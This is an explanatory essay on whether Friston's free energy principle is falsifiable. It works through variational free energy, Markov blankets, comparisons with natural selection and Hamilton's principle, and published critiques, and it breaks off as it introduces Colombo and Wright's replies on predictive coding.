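# Is the free energy principle falsifiable?

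## What does the free energy principle say, and why does Friston call it unfalsifiable?

The free energy principle is a mathematical account of how things keep themselves in existence. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, proposed it in the mid-2000s to describe the brain. He and his collaborators have since extended it to things as varied as quantum states, rocks, trees and societies, according to the entry on it in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Its central claim is that anything that persists as a distinct thing can be described as minimising a statistical quantity called variational free energy. Friston says that no observation could refute this claim, and he does not consider that a defect. Whether he is right depends a good deal on what the claim means, which in turn depends on what variational free energy is.

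### Surprisal and variational free energy

Variational free energy measures how well a belief about the world accounts for an observation, given a model of how the world produces observations. It is not a physical energy.

Statisticians call such a model a generative model: a joint probability distribution over observations and their hidden causes. Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, likens it to a recipe in which one first draws a hidden state w with prior probability p(w), then draws an observation x with probability p(x|w), the probability of x if w is the true state. The surprisal of an observation is the negative logarithm of its probability under the whole model, −ln p(x), and need not involve anyone feeling surprised. An observation with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, and less probable observations have higher surprisal.

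To find p(x) one must add up the contributions of every hidden state that might have produced x, and in a rich model the sum is too large to carry out. Variational free energy is a way round this. Take any provisional belief about the hidden state, written as a probability distribution q(w), and calculate

F = KL(q(w) || p(w)) + the average under q of −ln p(x|w).

The first term, the sum over the hidden states of q(w) ln[q(w)/p(w)], is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It is zero when the belief is the same as the prior and grows as the belief moves away from it. The second term measures how improbable the observation would be if a given hidden state were the true one, averaged over all the hidden states, with each state weighted by its probability under q. It is small when the belief favours states that make the observation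 likely. Proponents call the first term complexity and the second inaccuracy (or negative accuracy).

Suppose that a place is either cool, with prior probability 0.9, or hot, with prior probability 0.1. A thermometer gives a warm reading with probability 0.2 if the place is cool and 0.9 if it is hot. It now reads warm. The model gives that reading a probability of 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27, so its surprisal is −ln 0.27 = 1.309. By Bayes' rule the probability that the place is cool drops from 0.9 to 0.18/0.27, or two thirds. The free energy depends on what the observer now believes:

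| Belief (cool, hot) | Complexity | Inaccuracy | Free energy F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | 1.459 | 1.459 |
| Posterior (2/3, 1/3) | 0.201 | 1.108 | 1.309 |
| Overreaction (0.1, 0.9) | 1.758 | 0.256 | 2.014 |

An observer who ignores the thermometer and stays at the prior has a free energy of 1.459. One who leaps to near-certainty that the place is hot accounts for the reading very well, but has moved so far from the prior that the total is worse. The posterior gives 1.309, which is exactly the surprisal, and no other belief does as well. Rearranging the formula explains why:

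F = KL(q(w) || p(w|x)) − ln p(x).

A Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative, so F is never less than the surprisal, and equals it only when q is the posterior. Someone who minimizes F fully has therefore done Bayesian inference without first computing p(x). In most applications, as Gershman explains, researchers have to restrict q to a convenient family of distributions, and the best q in that family usually differs somewhat from the posterior.

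Active inference extends free energy minimisation from perception to the choice of actions. Besides revising its belief to suit the reading, an organism can act to obtain readings that are probable under its model. The observer in the example could walk somewhere cooler, since a reading that is not warm has a surprisal of only 0.315 under the same model.

### From brains to everything that persists

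So far this is a method of inference, and the suggestion that brains use it is an ordinary scientific hypothesis. Many theories in biology describe what things must do in order to exist. For the general principle, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, instead ask what things must do if they exist. To answer this, they define a "thing" using a few assumptions.

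They begin with a system whose state changes partly by regular laws and partly by random fluctuations. They then assume a non-equilibrium steady state, meaning that the system's statistics stay constant over the period of interest even though energy or matter flows through it. Lastly, they assume the system has a boundary called a Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside of the system statistically independent of the outside. In their example of a single cell, the internal states are those of the cell's interior, and the blanket consists of sensory states at the surface membrane and active states in the filaments just beneath it. The inside and outside influence each other only through the blanket.

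At steady state, every condition the system might be in has a probability. If we treat this distribution as the generative model, the conditions the system is usually in are probable and so have low surprisal. The mathematics of steady states then implies that one part of the system's average motion circulates among equally probable conditions, while another part runs from less probable conditions towards more probable ones, which offsets the scattering effect of the fluctuations. The system therefore appears to avoid surprise.

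Friston's favourite illustration comes from watching woodlice scurry about a garden when he was eight. He worked out that they had no aim. They moved faster in the sun and slower in the shade, so they collected in the shade. Anyone who mapped their positions would find that a woodlouse is likely to be in the shade, which makes it unsurprising to find one there. That person could correctly describe the woodlice as minimising surprisal, even if none of them was looking for shade.

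For each state of the sensory boundary, there is a most likely internal state and a probability distribution over what lies outside. To get from avoiding surprise to having beliefs, Friston and colleagues stipulate that this internal state encodes the distribution, which then serves as q. Because q is by definition the correct conditional distribution, free energy equals surprisal, so a system that tends towards low surprisal also tends towards low free energy. Much of the claim that cells and brains infer the causes of their sensations is therefore true by definition, though it sounds like a discovery.

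A real system can, however, fail to meet the principle's assumptions. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026) lists what the inferential reading requires beyond a blanket: a steady state over the system's whole configuration, and a smooth mapping between the average internal state and the average external state, given the blanket. Friston and colleagues say in a footnote that the straightforward version applies only where internal states and active states each outnumber sensory ones, which means large things with some internal activity. A rock is therefore a less obvious case than a cell. In a complaint known as the "Markov blanket trick", critics argue that a researcher who is free to draw the blanket after the fact can redescribe any dynamics as inference.

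### Friston's position

Karl Popper proposed falsifiability as the standard for telling science from other kinds of thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that, by this standard, a theory is scientific if some possible observation would contradict it. The law of the conservation of energy forbids perpetual motion machines, so a single working one would refute it. Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that light bends towards massive bodies, and the measurements of 1919 could have contradicted it. Popper thought psychoanalysis could accommodate anything a patient might do, and he considered this a weakness. He accepted that in practice one contrary result seldom refutes a theory, because the measurement may be wrong. He also did not claim that unfalsifiable ideas are worthless.

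The general principle is not falsifiable in this sense. Refuting it would require a thing that has a steady state and a blanket but does not tend towards its own probable states, and the definitions rule out such a thing.

Friston agrees that the free energy principle "cannot be falsified", any more than Hamilton's principle in mechanics can. His best-known statement of this is in *Of woodlice and men* (Friston, Fortier and Friedman, 2018), an interview in the bulletin of ALIUS, a research group that studies consciousness. He said there that about all one can do with the principle is ask whether measurable systems conform to it. He contrasted it with process theories, which are hypotheses about how a particular system minimises free energy and can be tested against evidence.

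Friston's main example of a process theory is predictive coding, in which higher levels of the cortex send predictions down to lower levels and receive back the errors in those predictions. Other process theories conform to the principle equally well, but he said some have fared badly against the evidence, such as the proposal that neurons draw random samples from the posterior. Anatomists could also check some consequences of predictive coding. One that Friston likes, from Stewart Shipp, is that no principal cell sends messages both up and down the cortical hierarchy. Finding many such cells would be some evidence against predictive coding but not against the free energy principle.

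Gershman's analysis supports Friston's logic. Deriving predictive coding from free energy minimisation requires adding a hierarchical model, a belief that factorises into Gaussian distributions, a quadratic approximation to the free energy, and gradient descent as the method of minimising it. When a prediction fails, any of these additions may be the reason. Gershman grants that a principle needs only to be mathematically sound. But he asks whether free energy minimisation is useful as a theory of the brain, and finds that its claims change with the assumptions added to it.

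The distinction is harder to apply because people use the names inconsistently. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) treats the principle as a mathematical construct and active inference as the process theory that experiments could refute. Yet Friston told ALIUS that he and his colleagues had started calling the principle itself "active inference". When a writer says that active inference is or isn't testable, readers have to work out which of the two is meant. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022), which Friston co-wrote, acknowledges that the principle's proponents first presented it as a theory, for instance as a "unified brain theory", which added to the confusion.

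When the interviewers pressed him on falsifiability, Friston replied that calling a framework falsifiable is a category error, because only a null hypothesis can be falsified. This is narrower than Popper's usage. A null hypothesis is an assumption used in statistical testing, usually that some effect is absent. Popper applied his criterion to theories, and on his account an accepted statement that something exists or happens at a given place and time can refute a theory without any null hypothesis. Friston's objection does hold if the principle is only a tool, since nobody can refute a differential equation solver or, to use the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's comparison, calculus. But the same encyclopedia entry also states the principle as a universal conditional: if something exists, its dynamics must minimise variational free energy. Popper's question does apply to a statement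 of that form. The principle escapes refutation because of its definition of "exists", not for the reason Friston gave.

Friston then argued that the hypothesis that a hypothesis is falsifiable is itself not falsifiable. He called this his favourite argument and said it usually keeps people quiet. It has some merit. Whether a hypothesis is falsifiable is a question of logic, which one answers without experiment, by looking for a possible observation that would contradict the hypothesis. Popper's criterion is likewise a proposal about how to classify theories, not an empirical theory. The remark therefore shows that some respectable statements about science can't be empirically refuted, which Popper never denied. But this doesn't make falsifiability a weak notion, just as validity is no weaker for being a question of logic. Nor does it give any reason to accept the free energy principle or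 to think that the principle has content. Friston had said he was amusing himself, so it is probably best to read the argument as playful.

His more serious point was that scientists do better to compare rival hypotheses by the evidence for each than to try to refute them one at a time. Many statisticians would agree, but this standard does little to help the principle. A hypothesis gains evidence in such a comparison by giving high probability to what researchers later observe, and the general principle gives no probabilities to particular observations until someone specifies a generative model. Friston and colleagues accept this, writing that to commit to a specific generative model is to commit to a specific and falsifiable theory. They also go slightly further than Friston did in 2018, allowing that the principle itself may be falsifiable insofar as its postulates refer to a particular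 class of phenomena. This concession looks right, because the claim that a given cell has a Markov blanket and a steady state could be false.

### The comparison with natural selection

Friston had admitted to a tautology some years before the interview. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) is written as a three-way conversation in which Friston speaks as a physicist, Christopher Thornton as an information theorist and Andy Clark as a philosopher. They discuss the objection that if organisms minimise surprise, they ought to find a dark, unchanging room and stay in it. Friston answers that surprise depends on the organism's model. A creature whose model predicts a rich and varied world will find the dark room surprising and leave, whereas cave animals stay. In short, he says, creatures that live in dark rooms can exist only if they can exist.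 "The tautology here is deliberate", he adds, and he likens it to the one in natural selection, where I am here because I am fit and I am fit because I am here.

In the dialogue, Thornton worries that this leaves the principle compatible with too much. He imagines four camera robots at a football ground, all minimising surprise, each with a different way of assigning probabilities to what it sees. When a pink blob appears, one robot crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view, another does nothing, a third wanders off and settles in front of a tartan flag, and the fourth recognises an elephant on the pitch and flees. All four behaviours are compatible with minimising surprise. Friston replies that selection would weed out the robots with poor models, and that for any given environment one model has the lowest free energy. Even so, the principle rules nothing out until the environment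 and the candidate models are described. When Clark again raises the objection that the principle is a tautology, Friston answers "Yes and no". He says it is a truism that agents which frequent unsurprising states are often in those states, but that the principle describes how this comes about, through something like perceptual inference.

Natural selection has long faced the charge that it is a tautology. If the fittest organisms are defined as those that leave the most offspring, then the claim that the fittest leave the most offspring is true by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* cites biologists who did define fitness this way. Popper himself once called the theory "almost tautological", but he withdrew the description in a 1978 article. *Karl Popper on the scientific status of Darwin's theory of evolution* (2010) reprints the passage, in which he wrote that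 severe tests of natural selection are difficult to find but some exist, and that in cases such as industrial melanism (the spread of dark forms of moth in sooty districts) one can watch selection at work. He also continued to value the theory as a research programme that raises problems and indicates what their solutions should look like.

Most philosophers of biology escape the tautology by treating fitness as a disposition, like fragility. A fit animal may die childless through bad luck, just as a fragile glass may never break. Biologists call it drift when chance makes reproductive success differ from what fitness would lead them to expect. Suppose they expect one population to outbreed another by seven to three, and the next generation comes out even. They can ask whether chance intervened or they misjudged the fitnesses, provided they can assess fitness without counting offspring, for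 example by studying how well the animals' traits suit their surroundings.

The general free energy principle has no counterpart to this. Its model of what is probable for a system comes from the statistics of that same system, so the model necessarily matches the system. A mismatch is possible only if a researcher fixes the generative model in advance and then checks whether the animal behaves accordingly, which tests a particular model of the animal rather than the principle.

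One reading of Darwinism suits Friston's comparison better. Dispositional definitions of fitness are hard to get right in detail. A lineage that leaves two offspring every year quadruples in two years, while one that alternates between one and three only triples, although the yearly average is the same. The definitions need correcting for cases like this, with no obvious end to the corrections. The philosopher Robert Brandon concluded that the general principle of natural selection is a schema for research, which need not be testable itself but yields testable claims once biologists fill it in for a given population and environment. Friston's division between principle and process theory is nearly the same, so on this reading the comparison is fair. It is much less fair to evolutionary theory as a whole, which on Popper's account includes Mendelian heredity, mutation and the descent of all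 life from a few simple ancestors, all of which observation could have contradicted. Darwinism's near-tautology is acceptable because it sits among these testable claims, and the free energy principle would need process theories with a comparable record to be in the same position.

In 2012 Friston seemed to accept an obligation like this. He ended the dialogue by saying he would "search for a better model" if a few years passed without neuronally plausible accounts of perception, attention, planning and the rest that appealed to free energy minimisation alone. That is a condition for abandoning a research programme, which is weaker than a condition for refuting a statement, but it did put the principle at some risk.

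Friston makes no such offer in *If I Exist, I Have Adapted* (Friston and Sobrado, 2026), an interview that *The Montréal Review* published in June 2026. He says the principle is "not a theory" but a tool, a rule or a method. He uses it to derive how he must behave from the fact that he exists, rather than to explain his behaviour by his need to survive. The interview doesn't include the word "falsifiable", but he does say that one can always describe the behaviour of anything with characteristic states as a search for evidence for its own generative model. Being always able to do this would be a fault in a theory of behaviour, the same one Popper found in psychoanalysis, but it might not be a fault in a principle of mechanics. Friston again compares his principle to Hamilton's.

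## Does the comparison with Hamilton's principle hold?

The comparison with Hamilton's principle is fair up to a point. Physicists have relied on Hamilton's principle for nearly two centuries, and they do not abandon it when a prediction fails. If the free energy principle is the same kind of principle, Friston is right not to regard its unfalsifiability as a defect. But Hamilton's principle also excludes some conceivable laws of motion, and physicists have long applied it successfully using short formulas. The comparison does not show that the free energy principle has either of these merits.

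### A thrown ball

Hamilton's principle picks out the path a system takes from all the paths it might have taken between the same two points in the same time. It uses a function called the Lagrangian. For a ball in flight, this is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, ½mv² − mgh, where m is the ball's mass, v its velocity, h its height and g the acceleration due to gravity. Summing the Lagrangian over the flight gives the action. According to the principle, the action of the actual path is stationary, meaning very small changes to the path leave the action almost unchanged. For a thrown ball, the stationary value is also the lowest.

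Suppose someone throws a ball straight up and catches it at the same height two seconds later, and take g to be 10 metres per second squared. We can imagine the ball rising to any height in that time, or not rising at all. The table gives the action for five imagined paths, all parabolas stretched to different heights:

| Highest point (metres) | Action per kilogram |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | −25 |
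| 5 | −33.3 |
| 7.5 | −25 |
| 10 | 0 |

A ball on a higher path has more potential energy, which lowers the action, but it has to move faster to complete the path in two seconds, which raises the action. The action is lowest for a path that peaks at 5 metres, which is how high a real ball would go.

To compare paths of every shape at once, physicists use the Euler–Lagrange equation, which requires the rate of change of ∂L/∂v to equal ∂L/∂h. Here ∂L/∂v is mv and ∂L/∂h is −mg, so mass times acceleration is −mg, and the acceleration is −g. *On Bayesian Mechanics* derives Newton's second law in the same way, but then wrongly says that the difference between the two energies adds up to zero along the path. For this ball, it adds up to −33.3 per kilogram.

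If the ball carried an electric charge and fell towards an oppositely charged plate, it would accelerate faster than g. A physicist would conclude that the Lagrangian was wrong, add a term for the electrical energy, and keep Hamilton's principle. Under Friston's division between principle and process theory, a failed prediction likewise counts only against the process theory.

Yet Hamilton's principle does exclude something. Suppose y oscillates like a weight on a spring, with an acceleration of −y, and the acceleration of x is minus the velocity of y. No Lagrangian in x and y yields these equations of motion. (Adding extra variables always makes a Lagrangian possible, but it then describes more than the original system.) The laws of nature could have had this form. *On Bayesian Mechanics* comes close to conceding this in a footnote, which calls it a "striking empirical fact" that ordinary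 physical systems conform to at least one symmetry or conservation principle. If so, no experiment can refute the mathematics of Hamilton's principle, but the claim that nature's laws have Lagrangians could have turned out false.

In the free energy principle, the generative model corresponds to the Lagrangian. A physicist can measure g by dropping a stone, then use one short Lagrangian to predict the path of any ball, including throws nobody has made yet. Physicists trust Hamilton's principle because many simple Lagrangians have passed such tests in mechanics, optics and electromagnetism. But a generative model derived from a woodlouse's own statistics fits the woodlouse by construction, so its fit gives the free energy principle no comparable support.

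### Are the two principles equivalent?

Proponents of the free energy principle have sometimes claimed more than a resemblance. Radomski and Dołęga (2024), in *Forced Friends*, count at least ten publications that compare the two principles. In one of them, from 2008, Friston described his optimisation scheme as "basically a restatement of Hamilton's principle of stationary action". Radomski and Dołęga argue that anyone who takes the two to be equivalent has to accept four propositions:

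1. The free energy principle applies to all biological systems.
2. Hamilton's principle does not apply to biological systems.
3. Two principles have the same scope if and only if they are logically equivalent.
4. The free energy principle and Hamilton's principle are logically equivalent.

These claims cannot all be true. If the two principles are equivalent, they cover the same systems, and since Hamilton's principle does not cover organisms, Friston's cannot either.

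The third proposition is too strong, because two principles might cover the same systems without being equivalent. This doesn't affect the argument, which depends only on the converse, that equivalent principles cover the same systems. Claiming instead that the free energy principle is a special case of Hamilton's principle doesn't help, because a special case cannot cover systems that the general principle excludes.

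The argument therefore depends mostly on the second proposition. Organisms lose energy to their surroundings as heat, and their processes do not run backwards, whereas Hamilton's principle, on Radomski and Dołęga's account, applies only to systems whose total energy stays constant. They examine one attempt to get round this restriction, Kuchling and colleagues' model of how tissues take shape. The model includes friction proportional to velocity and describes the average behaviour of groups of cells. Radomski and Dołęga reply that such simple friction is a poor approximation to many of the ways living things lose energy. They also point out that a modeller can make almost any system appear to conserve energy by redrawing its boundary to include whatever receives the lost energy. The requirement of constant energy is therefore too easy to satisfy without a theory of which groups of cells count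 as a system.

They accept a formal analogy. Ohm's law for electric current and Poiseuille's law for fluid in a pipe have the same mathematical form, with voltage in place of pressure and current in place of flow. Hamilton's principle and the free energy principle are more loosely alike. Both use the calculus of variations to minimise some quantity, the first to find a path and the second to find a belief.

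This kind of similarity can help mathematicians apply techniques from one field to another, but it is no evidence that the free energy principle applies to real organisms, or that it will do for biology what Hamilton's principle did for physics. Radomski and Dołęga draw a comparison with the Hopfield network, a model of memory that shares its equations with a model of disordered magnets. The network proved very fruitful, but nobody could have predicted that from the shared equations. So even if Hamilton's principle is respectable despite being unfalsifiable, that doesn't make the free energy principle respectable too.

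### Friction and noisy paths

The second proposition is too strong mathematically. If the ball moves through thick oil, it loses energy as heat, and drag slows it in proportion to its velocity, so its acceleration is −g − cv for some constant c. But if we multiply the original Lagrangian by e^(ct), the Euler–Lagrange equation gives exactly this motion. Radomski and Dołęga concede that an action exists for many dissipative systems, but reply that the two principles would then overlap only partially, and defenders would have to show how much.

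Recent versions of the free energy principle instead define the action of a path as its surprisal (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022, *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*). When a speck of dust sinks through water, for example, a law gives the velocity to expect at each place, f, and jostling by water molecules adds a random kick, ω. Large kicks are less probable than small ones, so the more kicking a path requires, the less probable it is and the greater its action. In the simplest case, leaving aside terms that do not involve the kick, each moment adds ω²/4Γ to the action, where Γ measures the strength of the noise. The path of least action then has no kicks, so the speck follows f.

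This definition does not require a steady state, and it does not require the speck to conserve energy. Physicists have used actions of this type for irreversible processes since the work of Lars Onsager and Stefan Machlup in 1953. Dissipation therefore does not rule out a principle of least action for organisms.

Some of the disagreement comes from two uses of the word "conservative". Radomski and Dołęga use it for a system whose energy is constant. Friston and colleagues use it for a particle large enough that random fluctuations no longer affect it, and they say such a particle always follows the path of least action. An animal that gives off heat could still be conservative in this second sense.

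Even in its path-based version, the free energy principle is not equivalent to Hamilton's principle. The ball's action adds up energies, while the speck's adds up departures from an expected velocity. The path-based version also rules out less than Hamilton's principle. The equations for x and y have no Lagrangian, but if we treat the two velocities as further variables and add a little noise to each, the system has a path action, and its most probable path obeys the equations. This works for any smooth law of motion, so we can't learn which law a system obeys by finding that it follows a path of least action in this sense. Radomski and Dołęga are right to call the relation an analogy, though dissipation is not the best reason for thinking so.

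### Which systems meet the assumptions?

The free energy principle needs a boundary between inside and outside to get from least action to inference, and the mathematics of that boundary has had to change. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) examined the derivation Friston published in 2013. They found two definitions of a Markov blanket in use: a boundary through which all influence between inside and outside passes, and a boundary whose present state makes inside and outside statistically independent. For each definition, they constructed systems that satisfy it but not the other.

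The two can differ. For example, the surface of a cell affected both its interior and the surrounding fluid an hour ago. The surface has changed since then, so its present state may not account for everything the interior and the fluid still have in common.

Biehl and colleagues also proved that the central result of the 2013 paper, the free energy lemma, was false as stated. According to the lemma, there is always a belief about the outside that depends only on the internal states and for which the system's motion reduces free energy. They found systems with no such belief. If the belief may also depend on the blanket, the lemma becomes true, but only trivially, because one can define the belief as the correct conditional distribution. They did not claim that the general idea could not be repaired, and their criticism does not apply to models that assume from the start that an agent minimises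 free energy.

Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, replied that some of the criticisms were correct but that none of them "confound" the principle. They explained that it applies only where both kinds of separation hold together, and admitted that early versions had not made this explicit. They also wrote that the principle does not claim that systems settling into a steady state minimise variational free energy, only that one can always read such systems as approximating approximate Bayesian inference. This claim is much weaker than the slogan. A theorem is immune to refutation by observation only if its conditions are correct, and here a central statement of the theory turned out to be false. Its proponents changed it, although no experiment was involved.

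Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, then asked how many systems meet the amended conditions. They studied the simplest plausible candidates, linear systems with weak coupling, in which each variable drifts back to a resting value while noise and small influences from other variables disturb it. Even in these systems, cutting every direct link between inside and outside does not usually produce a statistical blanket. If one sensory variable influences both sides with a strength of 0.1, and no active variable influences both, their formula gives a remaining dependence between inside and outside of about a twentieth of what a direct one-way influence of that strength would create. This dependence grows with the strength of the coupling.

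A second condition, which is harder to meet, is that the circulating part of the system's motion must not link the inside, the outside and the two parts of the boundary. In the systems that Aguilera and colleagues analysed, this requires each of these groups to influence its neighbour exactly as strongly as the neighbour influences it. Living things are seldom so symmetrical, because they depend on differences between what crosses a boundary inwards and what crosses it outwards.

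Their other objection would matter even if many systems qualified. The derivation connects free energy to an average flow, which is the average rate of change over all the occasions when the boundary is in a certain state. This can differ from how the most likely state changes over time, because that change depends on how the boundary itself is moving. In one of Aguilera and colleagues' examples, a system spirals in towards its resting point while the average flow points away from it. In the symmetrical systems that do qualify, the average flow is zero to a first approximation, yet the most likely external state keeps moving.

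Friston and colleagues had already said that the interpretation as inference holds only on average, as when neuroscientists average many recordings of the brain's response to a sound. Aguilera and colleagues reply that in evolution, a population may maximise fitness on average, but this average is little help in predicting what one animal with its own history will do next.

Defenders have conceded much of this. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, accepts that the derivations are largely correct and that the version based on steady states fits some simple systems poorly. He conjectures that the path-based version will restore the principle's explanatory power. That version does make the blanket easier to obtain. If we know only the boundary's present state, the inside and outside can still be linked through their shared past. Knowing the boundary's whole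 history removes that link, provided that the inside and outside don't influence each other directly, that they started out independent, and that separate noise affects each part.

But the path-based version is also less informative. *On Bayesian Mechanics* describes it as more minimalistic than the steady-state versions, because it does not specify the form of a system's motion and leaves open a whole class of paths that minimise free energy equally well. Defenders can have a principle that covers most things or one that lets us conclude something definite about how a thing moves, but they have not yet shown that a single principle can do both.

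### Organisms without a fixed list of states

All these versions start from a list of variables. For the ball, the list is its height and velocity, and it stays the same throughout the flight. The philosophers Matteo Colombo and Cory Wright report that organicists doubt biologists can draw up such a list for an organism, because living things keep producing new possibilities. Kathryn Nave argues in her book *A Drive to Survive* (2025) that organisms have no fixed set of possible states. A caterpillar has no wings, so a description of its possible states has no variable for wing angle. A few weeks later, describing the same animal requires that variable. If the set of possible states changes, the animal has no single probability distribution over it to maintain.

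A related objection is that the principle cannot describe systems whose behaviour depends on their history. *On Bayesian Mechanics* answers that the path-based version assumes neither a steady state nor constant statistics, and that even with a steady state, the circulating part of the motion depends on the path taken. This answer covers an animal whose habits change, but not one that needs new variables to describe it. In Friston and colleagues' path-based derivation, the system still has a fixed number of dimensions, and the law governing its motion must not change during the period being modelled. They suggest keeping that period short and treating slower changes separately.

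A fixed list of variables is a sensible way to model a caterpillar over an afternoon. But it does not describe what persists when the caterpillar becomes a moth, which is a weakness in a theory of how things keep themselves in existence. The organicists have not ruled out a larger list that covers both stages, since a biologist could include wing variables from the start and leave them unused until the wings develop. But the biologist would have to know in advance that wings were coming, and nobody knows in advance which traits a lineage will evolve over millions of years.

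*A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2025) states the principle as a conditional, that if parts of a system have Markov blankets, they track each other's statistics. If the mathematics is right, no observation of a cell could refute this, just as no survey of a field could refute the theorem that the angles of a flat triangle add up to 180 degrees. An experiment can still show that a particular cell lacks the required blanket, as a survey can show that a particular triangle is not flat.

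When an X-ray passes through a cell's membrane and breaks its DNA, the outside directly influences the inside. This counts against a researcher's claim that the membrane is the blanket. Redrawing the blanket afterwards to include the damaged DNA would be the "Markov blanket trick" again.

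## Does the principle explain anything about organisms and agents?

The free energy principle applies to a cell that has a suitable boundary and a steady state, but it isn't obvious that the principle helps explain how the cell stays alive. To examine this problem, Colombo and Wright (2018), in *First principles in the life sciences*, set out the argument for the principle step by step and compared it with the way biologists usually explain things.

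### Must everything that persists minimise free energy?

Their account uses an imaginary example from Friston and his colleague Klaas Stephan. An ordinary snowflake goes wherever the air carries it, and melts if it reaches warm air. A snowflake with wings could fly back to colder air and keep its form. The argument for the principle generalises from the winged snowflake. In condensed form, it runs:

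1. A system behaves adaptively if it acts on its surroundings so as to keep a non-equilibrium steady state and avoid abrupt changes such as melting.
2. A system does this if and only if it holds together by keeping its vital variables, such as temperature, within bounds.
3. A system keeps those variables within bounds if and only if it keeps the average surprisal of its sensory states below a limit.
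4. A system that minimises its free energy keeps its average surprisal below a limit, because free energy is never smaller than surprisal.
5. Therefore any system that minimises its free energy holds together.

Colombo and Wright also quote a 2013 paper in which Friston wrote that "systems that do not minimize free energy cannot exist". This is the converse of the argument's conclusion, which is that minimising free energy is sufficient for a system to persist. It doesn't follow that minimising free energy is necessary, because some systems could persist in other ways.

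Friston's statement follows only if we add another premise, that any system with low average surprisal also has low free energy. The mathematics does not guarantee this. In the thermometer example, a reading that is not warm has a surprisal of only 0.315, but an observer who gets that reading and stays 90% sure that the place is hot has a free energy of 3.85. The free energy is high because the belief is wrong. An organism could likewise live in favourable conditions while tracking them badly.

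In an earlier preprint, Colombo and Wright included the extra premise and concluded that a system must minimise free energy to hold together. In a footnote, they mention a reviewer's suggestion that free energy theorists may accept only the converse of the premise, and concede that the argument would then be invalid. In the published version, they adopt the converse and reverse the conclusion to match. They still say the reasoning shows that adaptive systems would be impossible unless the principle were true, which is a stronger claim than the argument supports.

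Friston stipulates that internal states encode the correct distribution, which supplies the missing premise by making free energy equal to surprisal. His 2013 statement is then true, but only because the stipulation rules out mistaken beliefs. If q instead stands for beliefs that an organism could get wrong, the premise becomes an empirical claim, and an organism that survives with mistaken beliefs is a counterexample.

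Other critics doubt that surprising states are always bad for an organism. Colombo and Wright repeat Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw's question of whether the first amphibian out of water should have dived back in. A defender can answer that exploring now may reduce surprise later. That is reasonable, but a defender could explain the opposite behaviour equally well, as with the camera robots at the football ground.

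### What kind of statement it is

Supporters have called the principle an axiom, a law of nature, an imperative and a tautology. Colombo and Wright argue that it is not an axiom in the strict sense, because free energy theorists derive it from other statements, though a derived statement can still serve as a first principle. They also deny that it is a mere stipulation, although its derivation contains several. They hold that it must be truth-apt, or capable of being true or false, since otherwise it could not be the conclusion of an argument. The philosopher Mel Andrews disputes their reading. They take "unfalsifiable" to mean that the principle would survive any scrutiny and that nobody could improve on it. By contrast, more accurate versions later replaced Galileo's principle about the swing of a pendulum.

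But a statement can be true without having empirical content. The philosopher Colin Klein, whom Colombo and Wright quote, says that "whatever tautologies do, they don't explain why things happen."

Colombo and Wright consider answering the charge of tautology by treating the probabilities in the principle as physical tendencies. They point out that it is not a tautology to say that dice produce odd numbers more often than threes. But we can work out a die's tendencies from its shape before anyone rolls it, whereas the general principle takes an organism's probabilities from the organism's own statistics. Organicists also doubt that an organism has a fixed list of states to take statistics over.

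The most favourable status Colombo and Wright suggest for the free energy principle is as a constraint that every mechanistic explanation must satisfy. The conservation of energy constrains engines in this way. It doesn't explain how any engine works, but engineers can use it to reject some designs without building them. It is hard to find a comparable use for the free energy principle. It would exclude a proposed mechanism only if an organism with that mechanism could not stay within the limits it needs to survive, and a biologist who knew that would already have rejected the proposal.

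### Woodlice without a mechanism

Many philosophers of biology are mechanists, who hold that to explain a phenomenon is to describe the parts, operations and organisation that produce it. On this view, saying that the heart circulates blood identifies a function, but explaining how the heart performs it requires describing its chambers, valves and contractions. Mechanists use the term "mechanism sketch" for an account that leaves out some of the parts. Colombo and Wright say that the free energy principle isn't obviously even a sketch, because it doesn't specify any parts or operations.

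Friston's woodlice example shows what is missing. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a garden is half sun and half shade, and that woodlice turn at random but move nine times as fast in the sun. On average, nine out of ten woodlice will be in the shade. Equal numbers then cross in each direction, because one fast woodlouse crosses the boundary as often as nine slow ones. Each woodlouse therefore spends 90% of its time in the shade. The surprisal of finding it there is −ln 0.9, or 0.105, compared with −ln 0.1, or 2.303, in the sun.

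Now suppose the woodlice walk at the same speed everywhere but can see the shade and steer towards it, with enough mistakes that they spend 10% of their time in the sun. The surprisals are again 0.105 and 2.303. Nobody could tell from these figures alone which kind of woodlouse is in the garden. An experimenter could find out by covering the ground with something sticky that holds every woodlouse to the same slow pace. The random walkers would spread out evenly, while the steerers would still collect in the shade.

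As a boy, Friston explained the woodlice's behaviour by their speed, a mechanistic hypothesis that could have been false. In the ALIUS interview he called it "exactly the same principle" as the one behind the free energy principle, but the explanation came from the speeds, not the principle. He also said that if the woodlice had basked in the sun while making exquisite inferences about drying out, there would have been no self-organisation to see. This is a fair objection to theories of the brain that leave out action, but both kinds of woodlouse act, so it does not help us choose between them.

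### The appeal to predictive coding

Free energy theorists can reply that process theories such as predictive coding supply the parts, which in predictive coding are populations of neurons that exchange predictions and errors. Colombo and Wright give four answers on the mechanists' behalf.

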